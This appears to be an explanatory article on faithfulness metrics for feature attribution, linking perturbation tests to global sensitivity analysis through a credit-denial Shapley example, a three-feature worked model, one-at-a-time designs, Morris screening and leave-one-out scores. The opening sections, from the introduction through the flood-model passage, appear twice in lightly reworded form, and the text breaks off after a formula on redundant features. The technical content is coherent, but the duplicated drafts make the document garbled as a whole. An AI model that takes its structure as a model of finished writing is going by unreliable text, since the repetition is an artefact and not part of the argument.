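# What global sensitivity analysis teaches about faithfulness metrics for feature attribution

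## Feature attribution, tests of its faithfulness, and sensitivity analysis

A feature attribution assigns each input of a predictive model a numerical score for how much it contributed to one particular output. The inputs, or features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the entries in a loan application. Researchers in explainable AI have published dozens of methods for computing these scores, as well as tests, called faithfulness metrics, of how well the scores match the model's actual behaviour. Many of these tests work by changing some of the features and recording what happens to the output. Researchers in sensitivity analysis, a field that developed around simulation models of rivers, reactors and the climate, have studied the same operation since the 1970s.

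### A declined credit application

Lending is a concrete case, because creditors in the United States have to give reasons when they turn an applicant down. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo simulated the records of 50,000 credit-card customers and trained a neural network to predict, from ten facts about a customer, the chance of a default within 18 months. Their example rule declined anyone above 25 percent, including one applicant at 29.4 percent. To explain that refusal, they compared the applicant with a reference applicant who had the 75th-percentile value on each of the ten facts and a predicted chance of default of 1.6 percent.

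In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default, the scale analysts usually use to fit such models), the two applicants were 3.241 apart. The attribution divides that gap among the ten facts. It assigned 1.928, or 59.5 percent, to credit age, meaning how long ago the applicant first took out a credit product. It assigned 1.010 (31.2 percent) to credit inquiries in the past 12 months, 0.186 to card inquiries over 24 months and 0.112 to average card balance. Three measures of overdue debt received exactly zero because their values were the same for the applicant and the reference, and the remaining three facts received close to zero. The same network's attribution for a second applicant, who had several accounts overdue and a predicted default chance of 85.8 percent, was very different, with about three quarters of the gap assigned to overdue debt and about a quarter to credit age. An attribution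 describes one output for one input, so it has to be recalculated for each applicant.

### Why an attribution needs testing

The ten numbers add up to the gap exactly, but the method guarantees this for any reference applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that, for the same kind of attribution, an exact sum shows that the list accounts for the chosen comparison but leaves open whether the comparison was the right one. Nair and colleagues ran into a related ambiguity. Their two counts of inquiries were highly correlated, so they merged them, along with some other overlapping facts, and recomputed. The merged inquiries received 1.173, whereas the separate counts had added up to 1.196. Neither figure is a mistake; they differ slightly because the two calculations group the facts differently.

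If a model adds up separate terms, one for each feature, the right attribution is uncontroversial, because each feature's contribution is the change in its own term between the reference and the applicant. When features interact, part of the change belongs to two or more features jointly, and somebody has to choose a rule for dividing it. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that machine learning has no definition of a true feature importance. The rules in use give different results. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features.

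Testers have no correct list to compare an explanation against, so they compare it against the model itself. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Faithfulness matters legally for credit notices, because the official interpretation of the US rule requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. An unfaithful notice could name an innocuous factor when the decision was based on a protected characteristic. In medicine, an unfaithful explanation could lead a clinician to trust a diagnosis based on the wrong evidence.

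### How a perturbation test works

The tester starts with an input, the model's output for that input, and an attribution. The tester then replaces the values of some features, leaves the others unchanged, and runs the model again. The output should change a lot if the attribution gave the replaced features high scores, and barely change if it gave them low scores. The tester repeats this with other selections of features and combines all the comparisons into a single score.

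Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness test into three choices: which comparisons to make, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the responses. They rewrote eight published metrics in this form. In faithfulness correlation, the tester replaces random, equal-sized groups of features and correlates the drop in output with the sum of each group's attribution scores. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the tester removes the features the explanation names, and sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when the tester keeps only those features. Deletion and insertion curves track the output as the tester replaces or restores features one at a time, in the order the attribution gives. Researchers first built many of these metrics for image and text classifiers, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with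 Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adapts them to the models behind chatbots. A few tests retrain the model without the features in question instead of probing a fixed model.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the tester has to substitute a reference value, which many papers call a baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices: zero, the population average, a value drawn from the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image. In the credit example, all ten reference values came from the reference applicant.

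Once the input and the reference values are fixed, only the choice of which features to keep can vary. The string z records this choice with one digit per feature, which is 1 if the feature keeps its actual value and 0 if it takes its reference value. The masked model v(z) is the model's output under that setting, minus the output when every feature takes its reference value. The subtraction is a convenience that makes v equal to zero when no feature is kept. Ten features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, and each extra feature doubles that number. For a given input and a single set of reference values, a perturbation test can measure only the values of v at these settings.

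### A model with three features

A masked model small enough to work through by hand is

v(z) = 3z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ − 1.5z₁z₂

It has three features and so eight settings. In the table, 110 means that features 1 and 2 keep their actual values and feature 3 takes its reference value.

| Setting z₁z₂z₃ | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output v(z) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |

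Restoring feature 1 alone raises the output by 3, and restoring feature 2 alone raises it by 2. Restoring both raises it by 3.5, not 5. The shortfall of 1.5 is an interaction, the part of a joint change in output that the features' separate effects do not explain. A negative interaction like this one arises when two features carry some of the same information, as two overlapping counts of credit inquiries might. Feature 3 has no interactions, so restoring it adds 1 whether or not the other two are restored.

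A main effect is the part of the output that depends on one feature alone, averaged over the others. The simplest way to weight the average is to treat every setting of the other features as equally likely. With feature 1 replaced, the four outputs are 0, 2, 1 and 3, which average 1.5. With feature 1 kept, they are 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5, which average 3.75. Keeping feature 1 therefore raises the output by 2.25 on average. The same calculation gives 1.25 for feature 2 and 1 for feature 3.

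The Shapley value reaches a single number per feature by another route. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and several of the best-known attribution methods build on it, including the one in the credit example. Imagine restoring the features one at a time, starting from 000, and crediting each with the rise in output at the moment it enters. The credit depends on the order. Feature 1 earns 3 if it enters before feature 2 and only 1.5 if it enters after, because by then the interaction has taken its share. The Shapley value averages the credit over all possible orders. Three features have six orders, and feature 1 precedes feature 2 in exactly three of them, so:

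- feature 1 receives (3 + 1.5) / 2 = 2.25
- feature 2 receives (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25
- feature 3 receives 1 in every order, hence 1

The three values add up to 4.5, the output with everything restored. For a model with d features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the masked model's output when only the features in S keep their actual values. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Nair and colleagues arrived at the same averages from first principles for two and three features before they recognised the general rule, and they consider the exact calculation practicable up to about 20 features.

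In this example, the Shapley values equal the equally weighted main effects because no interaction involves more than two features. If all three features interacted jointly, each feature's Shapley value would include a third of that interaction, while its main effect would include a quarter.

The example also shows how a test works. With the Shapley values as the attribution, replacing features 1 and 2 should lower the output by 2.25 + 1.25 = 3.5, and it does, from 4.5 to 1. Replacing features 1 and 3 should lower the output by 3.25, but it falls only to 2, a drop of 2.5. A metric called infidelity averages the squares of such gaps over many replacements.

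Other metrics can rank two explanations in opposite ways on this same model. Suppose one explanation lists features 1 and 2 as the important pair, and another lists features 1 and 3. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the tester replaces the pair. The output falls by 3.5 for the first explanation and by 2.5 for the second, so the first scores better. Sufficiency measures how close the output stays to its full value of 4.5 when the tester keeps only the pair. The output is 3.5 for the first explanation and 4 for the second, so the second scores better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each reverse the others' ranking in this way. They attribute the conflict to an ambiguity in the explanation itself, which can mean either that the output depends on the listed features or that those features are enough to produce it.

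### Sensitivity analysis

Engineers have worked for decades on a version of this problem in which a hydraulic formula replaces the neural network and physical quantities replace the applicant's record. *The future of sensitivity analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, 2021) describes sensitivity analysis as the study of how a system's inputs influence its outputs. Modellers use it to understand how processes combine, simplify models, decide which measurements are worth paying for, and check whether a policy recommendation still holds when its assumptions change.

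*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) illustrates the field with a simplified formula that predicts how far a river's highest water level of the year will be above or below the dyke protecting an industrial site. The formula has eight inputs, including the peak flow, the roughness of the riverbed, the height of the dyke and the width of the channel. Each input has a probability distribution. For most inputs, the distribution represents natural variation or ignorance of the true value, but for the dyke height it represents the range of designs under consideration.

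Analysts commonly ask one of two questions about such a model. The first is which inputs matter most, which the field calls factor prioritisation and this reference calls ranking. The second is which inputs they can fix at a convenient value without losing anything that matters. In the flood example, Iooss and Lemaître answered the fixing question with a quick screening of 45 model runs. It showed that the length of the river stretch, its width and the upstream water level had no influence, so they set all three to their most likely values. To rank the inputs, they fitted a linear approximation to 100 further runs. Peak flow came first, with about 28 percent of the variance in the water level relative to the dyke, and dyke height was close behind with 26 percent. They warn that such estimates can shift noticeably between samples of that size.

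## Feature attribution, tests of its faithfulness, and sensitivity analysis

A feature attribution gives each input of a predictive model a number that scores how much it contributed to one particular output. The inputs, or features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the entries in a loan application. Researchers in explainable AI have published dozens of attribution methods. They have also published faithfulness metrics, which test how well an attribution matches the model's behaviour. Many of these tests involve changing some of the features and recording what happens to the output. Researchers in sensitivity analysis, a field that developed around simulation models of rivers, reactors and the climate, have studied the same operation since the 1970s.

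### A declined credit application

Lending is a concrete example, because creditors in the United States have to give reasons when they turn an applicant down. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at Wells Fargo simulated records for 50,000 credit-card customers and trained a neural network to predict, from ten facts about a customer, the chance of a default within 18 months. Their example rule declined anyone whose predicted chance was above 25 percent, and one applicant's was 29.4 percent. To explain the refusal, they compared this applicant with a reference applicant who had the 75th-percentile value on each of the ten facts and a predicted chance of default of 1.6 percent.

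The two applicants were 3.241 apart in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default, the scale on which analysts usually fit such models). The attribution divides that gap among the ten facts. Credit age, the time since the applicant first took out a credit product, received 1.928, or 59.5 percent. Credit inquiries in the past 12 months received 1.010 (31.2 percent), card inquiries over 24 months 0.186 and average card balance 0.112. Three measures of overdue debt received exactly zero because the applicant and the reference had the same values for them, and the remaining three facts received close to zero. The same network's attribution was very different for a second applicant, who had several accounts overdue and a predicted default chance of 85.8 percent. Overdue debt received about three quarters of that applicant's gap and credit age about a quarter. An attribution describes one output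 for one input, so each applicant needs a separate calculation.

### Why an attribution needs testing

The ten numbers add up to the gap exactly, but the method guarantees this for any reference applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that, for this kind of attribution, an exact sum shows that the list accounts for the chosen comparison, but not whether that comparison was the right one. Nair and colleagues found a related ambiguity when they merged their two counts of inquiries, which were highly correlated, along with some other overlapping facts, and recomputed. The merged inquiries received 1.173, whereas the separate counts had added up to 1.196. The difference is small, and neither figure is a mistake, because the two calculations group the facts differently.

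The right attribution is uncontroversial for a model that adds up a separate term for each feature. Each feature's contribution is the change in its own term between the reference and the applicant. When features interact, part of the change belongs to two or more features jointly, and someone has to choose a rule for dividing it. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that machine learning has no definition of a true feature importance. The rules in use disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features.

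Testers have no correct list to compare an explanation against, so they check it against the model itself. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. For credit notices this is a legal matter, because the official interpretation of the US rule requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. An unfaithful notice could name an innocuous factor when a protected characteristic decided the case. In medicine, an unfaithful explanation could lead a clinician to trust a diagnosis that rests on the wrong evidence.

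### How a perturbation test works

The tester starts with an input, the model's output for that input, and an attribution. The tester then replaces the values of some features, leaves the others unchanged, and runs the model again. The output should change a lot if the attribution gave the replaced features high scores, and barely change if it gave them low scores. The tester repeats this with other sets of features and combines the comparisons into a single score.

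Shanklin and colleagues break such a test into three choices: which comparisons to make, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the responses. They rewrote eight published metrics in this form. In faithfulness correlation, for instance, the tester replaces random, equal-sized groups of features and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the attribution scores in each group. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the tester removes the features that the explanation names, and sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when the tester keeps only those features. Deletion and insertion curves track the output as the tester replaces or restores features one at a time in the attribution's order. Researchers first built many of these metrics for image and text classifiers, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions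 with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adapts the approach to decoder-only language models, the kind behind chatbots. A few tests retrain the model without the features in question instead of probing a fixed model.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the tester replaces it with a reference value, which many papers call a baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices: zero, the population average, a value from the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image. In the credit example, all ten reference values came from the reference applicant.

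Once the tester has chosen an input and its reference values, they can vary only which features to keep. The string z has one digit per feature, which is 1 if the feature keeps its actual value and 0 if it takes its reference value. The masked model v(z) is the model's output under that setting minus its output when every feature takes its reference value, so v is zero when every digit of z is 0. With ten features, z has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, and each extra feature doubles the number. For a given input and a single set of reference values, these values of v are all that a perturbation test can reveal about the model.

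### A model with three features

A masked model small enough to work through by hand is

v(z) = 3z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ − 1.5z₁z₂

It has three features and therefore eight settings. In the table, 110 means that features 1 and 2 keep their actual values and feature 3 takes its reference value.

| Setting z₁z₂z₃ | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output v(z) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |

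Restoring feature 1 alone raises the output by 3, and restoring feature 2 alone raises it by 2. Restoring both raises it by only 3.5, not the 5 that the separate effects add up to. The shortfall of 1.5 is an interaction, the part of a joint change in output that the features' separate effects do not explain. A negative interaction like this one can arise when two features carry some of the same information, as two overlapping counts of credit inquiries might. Feature 3 does not interact with the other two, so restoring it adds 1 whether or not they are restored.

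A main effect is the part of the output that depends on one feature alone, averaged over the others. The simplest choice of weights for this average treats every setting of the other features as equally likely. With feature 1 replaced, the four outputs are 0, 2, 1 and 3, which average 1.5. With feature 1 kept, they are 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5, which average 3.75. Keeping feature 1 raises the output by 2.25 on average. The same calculation gives 1.25 for feature 2 and 1 for feature 3.

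The Shapley value reaches a single number per feature by another route. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and several of the best-known attribution methods build on it, including the one in the credit example. Imagine restoring the features one at a time, starting from 000, and crediting each with the rise in output at the moment it enters. The credit depends on the order. Feature 1 earns 3 if it enters before feature 2 and only 1.5 if it enters after, because the interaction then counts against it. The Shapley value averages the credit over all possible orders. Three features have six orders, and feature 1 precedes feature 2 in exactly three of them, so:

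- feature 1 receives (3 + 1.5) / 2 = 2.25
- feature 2 receives (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25
- feature 3 receives 1 in every order, hence 1

The three values add up to 4.5, the output with everything restored. For a model with d features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the masked model's output when only the features in S keep their actual values. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Nair and colleagues derive the same averages from first principles for two and three features before they turn to the general rule, and they consider the exact calculation practicable up to about 20 features.

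In this example the Shapley values match the equally weighted main effects because no interaction involves more than two features. If all three features interacted jointly, each feature's Shapley value would include a third of that interaction, and its main effect would include a quarter.

The example also shows how a faithfulness test works. The Shapley values imply that replacing features 1 and 2 will lower the output by 2.25 + 1.25 = 3.5, and it does fall by 3.5, from 4.5 to 1. They imply that replacing features 1 and 3 will lower the output by 3.25, but it falls by only 2.5, to 2. The infidelity metric averages the squares of such gaps over many replacements.

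Other metrics can rank two explanations in opposite orders on this same model. Suppose one explanation lists features 1 and 2 as the important pair, and another lists features 1 and 3. To score comprehensiveness, the tester replaces the listed pair. The output falls by 3.5 for the first explanation and 2.5 for the second, so the first scores better. To score sufficiency, the tester keeps only the listed pair. The output is then 3.5 for the first and 4 for the second, compared with 4.5 for the full input, so the second scores better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can conflict in this way. They trace the conflict to the explanation itself, which doesn't specify whether the output depends on the listed features or whether those features are enough to produce it.

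### Sensitivity analysis

Engineers have worked for decades on the same problem with a hydraulic formula in place of the neural network and physical quantities in place of the applicant's record. *The future of sensitivity analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, 2021) describes sensitivity analysis as the study of how a system's inputs influence its outputs. Modellers use it to understand how processes combine, to simplify models, to decide which measurements are worth paying for, and to see how much an expected outcome depends on the assumptions behind it.

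*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) illustrates the field with a simplified formula that predicts how a river's highest water level of the year compares with the top of a dyke protecting an industrial site. The formula has eight inputs, including the river's peak flow, the roughness of the riverbed, the height of the dyke and the width of the channel. Each input has a probability distribution. For most inputs, the distribution represents natural variation or ignorance of the true value, but for the dyke height it represents the range of designs under consideration.

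Analysts commonly use such a model either to rank its inputs by importance or to find inputs they can fix at a convenient value without losing anything important. In the flood example, Iooss and Lemaître first ran a quick screening with 45 runs of the model. They found that the length of the river stretch, its width and the upstream water level had no influence, and fixed all three at their most likely values. To rank the inputs, they fitted a linear approximation to 100 further runs. Peak flow ranked first, accounting for about 28 percent of the variance in the overflow, followed by dyke height with 26 percent.

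The central question in sensitivity analysis is how to vary the inputs. Local analysis starts from one nominal setting, usually with each input at its central value, and measures how the output responds to small changes around it, often through partial derivatives. This takes little computation, but it describes the output's behavior only near that setting. Global analysis varies all the inputs together across their whole ranges, so it can detect interactions and curvature that small changes around a single point may miss.

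"Local" and "global" mean something else in explainable AI, where a local explanation concerns one prediction and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A perturbation test of an attribution is local in that sense. But if the tester keeps and replaces features in many combinations, the test covers the whole range of the masked model, and a sensitivity analyst would call it a global analysis of v. Unlike the inputs of the flood model, whose probability distributions somebody has to defend on physical grounds, the switches of a masked model have no distribution until the tester decides how often each combination should occur.

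### Two fields with a shared mathematics

The mathematics behind both fields is older than either. In 1948 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding provided the basis for writing a function of many variables as a constant, plus terms in single variables, plus terms in pairs, and so on. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces sensitivity analysis both to this work and to the design of laboratory and field experiments, which Ronald Fisher formalised in the 1920s and 1930s. Cheap computing then let modellers run experiments on simulations. In 1991 Max Morris published a screening method that sorts many inputs with few runs. In 1993 the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' used a decomposition of Hoeffding's kind to give each input, and each combination of inputs, a share of the output's variance. According to the tribute *Ilya M. Sobol' (1926–2025)*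 (Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad, 2026), he wanted to know how much of an output's uncertainty each uncertain input causes. Andrea Saltelli did much to turn these methods into a discipline, by producing handbooks and by working with Toshimitsu Homma on a measure that counts an input together with all its interactions. A regular conference series began in 1995.

Global sensitivity analysis has been adopted more slowly than its theory has developed. Tarantola, Saltelli and colleagues searched the literature and found that global methods account for roughly a fifth of publications on sensitivity analysis. Local methods remain the norm in practically every discipline.

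Scholbeck and colleagues argue in a position paper that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that researchers rebuilt parts of the older field largely on their own, without crediting it. Their main example is Hoeffding's decomposition. Jerome Friedman redeveloped the approach in 2001 as partial dependence, which plots a model's average output against one or two features, and many people in machine learning now know the decomposition as functional ANOVA without knowing its roots in sensitivity analysis. Ablation analysis, which changes a configuration one setting at a time, closely resembles an old design from sensitivity analysis. Scoring features in groups became a topic in machine learning only recently, after decades of work on grouped inputs elsewhere. Scholbeck and colleagues also argue that sensitivity analysts state a question, such as ranking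 or fixing, and choose a measure to suit it, whereas in machine learning the method often determines what importance means.

The two fields were never completely separate. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2021) put 26 explanation methods into one framework, including SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, and Shapley effects, a measure from sensitivity analysis. Machine learning has also contributed methods to sensitivity analysis, notably for correlated features, an area where Scholbeck and colleagues consider sensitivity analysis less mature than machine learning. In a neighbouring area, however, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) find in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that explainable AI and surrogate modelling, which builds fast approximations to slow simulations, have largely evolved as distinct fields.

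The position paper argues from resemblances and dates, which show that the older work came first but are weaker evidence of who had read it. Its examples are methods for producing explanations, but the comparison also applies to the tests that judge those explanations, because they too change inputs and record outputs. Which of the errors that sensitivity analysts have found in their own methods do perturbation-based faithfulness tests repeat? Where do the two problems differ too much for the comparison to hold? What would a faithfulness test contain if it adopted the parts of sensitivity analysis that do apply?

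## Changing one feature at a time, and the screening method that replaced it

The simplest way to find out which inputs matter to a model is to vary each one while holding the others fixed. Sensitivity analysts call this a one-at-a-time design. The analyst sets every input to a nominal value, usually the best estimate, then moves each in turn to the ends of its range and back. If each input is changed to only one new value, a model with d inputs needs d + 1 runs, including the run at the nominal values. The results are easy to interpret because any change in the output must come from the one input that moved.

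Changing one input at a time is enough for a linear model, in which a given change to an input has the same effect whatever the values of the other inputs. For other models, it can miss a lot. Andrea Saltelli, in *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016), gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only at a particular combination of inputs. An analyst who returns to the central values before each change never reaches that combination.

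### The geometry of the unexplored corners

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave the objection a geometric form. Rescale each input to run from 0 to 1, so that all the possible combinations make up a cube with d dimensions, and start from its centre. Moving one input to the end of its range covers a distance of ½ and stops in the middle of a face. Every point that the design can reach therefore lies in the ball of radius ½ that just fits inside the cube. The volume of that ball is

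V(d) = π^(d/2) × (½)^d / Γ(d/2 + 1)

where Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions, with Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers. The cube has volume 1, so V(d) is also the fraction of the cube that the ball fills. For ten inputs,

V(10) = π⁵ / (5! × 2¹⁰) = 306.02 / 122,880 ≈ 0.0025

The inscribed ball fills 79 percent of a square and 52 percent of an ordinary cube, but only 0.25 percent of a ten-dimensional cube. The rest of the volume lies towards the corners, where several inputs are far from their nominal values at once. Even 0.25 percent overstates how much the one-at-a-time design explores, since it visits only a few points on the lines through the centre.

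The figure is easy to over-read, because no finite set of points fills any volume, and even a hundred random points would leave a ten-dimensional cube almost empty. But random points can land anywhere in the cube, so an average over them estimates the average over the whole cube. The one-at-a-time design misses the same region however often the analyst repeats it. How much that matters depends on the model. If the features don't interact, the model's output in the corners can be worked out from the single changes.

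### A habit that survived the argument

Nearly a decade later the practice was still common. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) reported that 42 percent of the highly cited papers they reviewed failed the elementary requirement to explore the input space properly. According to the preprint (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017), they took the twenty most cited papers from 2012 to 2017 in each of 19 subject areas, read 324 papers and kept 280. The 42 percent is the share that used one-at-a-time designs when only those and global methods are counted. When papers with an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis are also counted, 34 percent used one-at-a-time designs, 41 percent used global methods, and 25 percent fell into neither group.

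Changing one input at a time is acceptable when the model is linear, so the reviewers also looked at the models. They could confirm linearity in only about 7 percent of cases. In 57 papers, a fifth of the sample, the analysis changed one input at a time in a clearly nonlinear model. That fifth is probably the safest figure to take from the review. Saltelli's 2016 article had put the faulty share at 96 percent, but that estimate relied on a keyword search that counted papers using "sensitivity analysis" to mean something else and missed simple global analyses.

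The preprint also suggests that modellers keep changing one input at a time because they trust their baseline and don't like to move far from it, because a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change together, and because exploring the inputs honestly may produce a range of outcomes too wide to be useful to the client. Researchers who have known about the problem for years still make this mistake, so it would be surprising if faithfulness testers, most of whom come from another field, had avoided it.

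### Morris screening

Max Morris's method of 1991 keeps the single moves and gives up the fixed starting point. His paper, *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, builds its plans from one-at-a-time designs that are each randomised separately. The basic measurement is the elementary effect, the change in output when one input moves by a step Δ while the others stay at a sampled setting:

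EEᵢ(x) = [ f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, x_d) − f(x) ] / Δ

Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, describe the procedure, which goes as follows:

1. Divide each input's range into p levels and choose a step. A convenient choice is Δ = p / [2(p − 1)], which is ⅔ of the range when there are four levels.
2. Pick a random point on the resulting grid and run the model there.
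3. Move one input by Δ and run the model again. From the new point, move another input, and continue in random order until every input has moved once. This path, called a trajectory, takes d + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per input.
4. Start again from a new random point. After r trajectories, typically between 10 and 50, the analyst has r elementary effects for each input at a cost of r(d + 1) runs.

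Step 3 reduces the number of runs because each run ends one comparison and begins the next. Measuring every effect with its own pair of runs would take 2rd runs, nearly twice as many. Although only one input changes at each step, Saltelli and colleagues classify the method as global because it measures the effects at many places in the input space.

Morris summarised each input's effects by their mean, μ, and their standard deviation, σ. The mean estimates the input's overall influence. The standard deviation is zero if the input has the same effect everywhere, and it grows when the effect depends on the input's own level (curvature) or on the other inputs (interaction). An input that raises the output in some places and lowers it in others can have a mean near zero and still be important, so Campolongo and colleagues added the mean of the absolute effects, μ*, which requires no further model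 runs. When μ* is high, a high μ means that the input always moves the output in the same direction, while a low μ means that the direction depends on the input values.

The absolute value also lets the analyst move several inputs as a group, because it no longer matters if some go up while others go down. Campolongo and colleagues tried this with ten trajectories on a test function with nine inputs. In the hardest of their three cases, where every group mixed important and unimportant inputs, the method correctly found that the three groups were similar in importance but swapped the second and third.

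In a later variant, the radial design, the analyst picks a random starting point and changes one input at a time, returning to that point after each change, then repeats the process from other random points. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* (2011) found that this design estimates elementary effects better than Morris's trajectories do, and noted that an ordinary one-at-a-time analysis is a radial design with only one starting point. An analyst who already runs such an analysis can therefore improve it simply by repeating it from more starting points.

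Some people already use Morris screening to explain fitted machine-learning models. Scholbeck and colleagues list applications to genomic prediction and to a crop model, and *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) includes it among the explanation methods it benchmarks, using the InterpretML software. The formula in that benchmark averages the signed effects, so positive and negative effects can still cancel, which is the problem μ* was meant to solve. These applications use the method to produce explanations, but its relevance to testing explanations is easier to see on a masked model.

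### The three-feature model from both ends

In a masked model, each feature has two levels, replaced and kept, and the only possible step is from one to the other. An elementary effect is therefore the rise in output when the tester restores one feature, with the others in some fixed setting. Take the earlier model again:

v(z) = 3z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ − 1.5z₁z₂

A one-at-a-time test can start from the full input, where the output is 4.5, and remove each feature alone. The output drops by 1.5 for feature 1, 0.5 for feature 2 and 1 for feature 3, so the ranking is 1, 3, 2. The test can also start from the empty input and add each feature alone. The output then rises by 3, 2 and 1, so the ranking is 1, 2, 3. Both sets of numbers are exact, but the order of features 2 and 3 depends on the starting point.

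The one-at-a-time tests disagree because the elementary effect of feature 2 takes two values, and each test measures only one of them. Restoring feature 2 raises the output by 2 in the two settings without feature 1, and by 0.5 in the two settings with it. Across all four settings, the mean effect is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75.

| Feature | Drop when removed from full input | Rise when added to empty input | Mean elementary effect | Standard deviation |
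|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The standard deviation is more informative here than in ordinary screening, because a feature with only two levels cannot have a curved effect. Any spread must therefore come from interactions. The standard deviation doesn't show which features interact, but in this model feature 3's is zero, which leaves only one possible pair.

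Morris's usual sample sizes are large enough for screening but can be too small for ranking. In this example, with ten trajectories, the standard error of feature 2's mean is about 0.75/√10 = 0.24, almost as large as the 0.25 gap between features 2 and 3. Ten trajectories would show that all three features matter and that two of them interact, but could easily put features 2 and 3 in the wrong order.

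### Leave-one-out scores

Removing each feature alone from the full input is a standard procedure in explainable AI, usually called leave-one-out. The score for feature i is v(all features) − v(all features except i). Some researchers use these scores as an attribution, and others use them to evaluate attributions produced by other methods.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) includes a test of the second sort. The test shifts one feature at a time by a fixed amount, records how far the prediction moves, and computes the rank correlation between those movements and the sizes of the attribution scores. For models of Californian house prices, the average correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME, another popular attribution method. For models of wine quality, which use eleven correlated chemical measurements, it fell to 0.29 and 0.31. Random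 attributions scored about zero.

Spieker and colleagues say that a violation of their tests need not be a failure of the explanation method, so the low scores on wine don't necessarily mean that the attributions are bad. They also found that shifting features with near-zero attribution often changed the output, and they give interactions as one possible reason.

The three-feature model supports their caution. Its Shapley values, which equal the mean elementary effects in the table, rank the features 1, 2, 3. The leave-one-out drops rank them 1, 3, 2, so the rank correlation is 0.5. An attribution that listed the leave-one-out drops would score 1. If the tester instead added single features to the empty input, the Shapley values would score 1 and the leave-one-out list 0.5. The two tests differ only in the input from which the tester changes single features. A low correlation can therefore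 mean that an attribution is bad, or that it is good but averages over settings the test doesn't cover, and the tester can't tell which from the score alone.

### Redundant features

Redundancy is the worst case for leave-one-out. Suppose a model's output is 1 if either of two features is present and 0 if both are absent:

w(z) = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂

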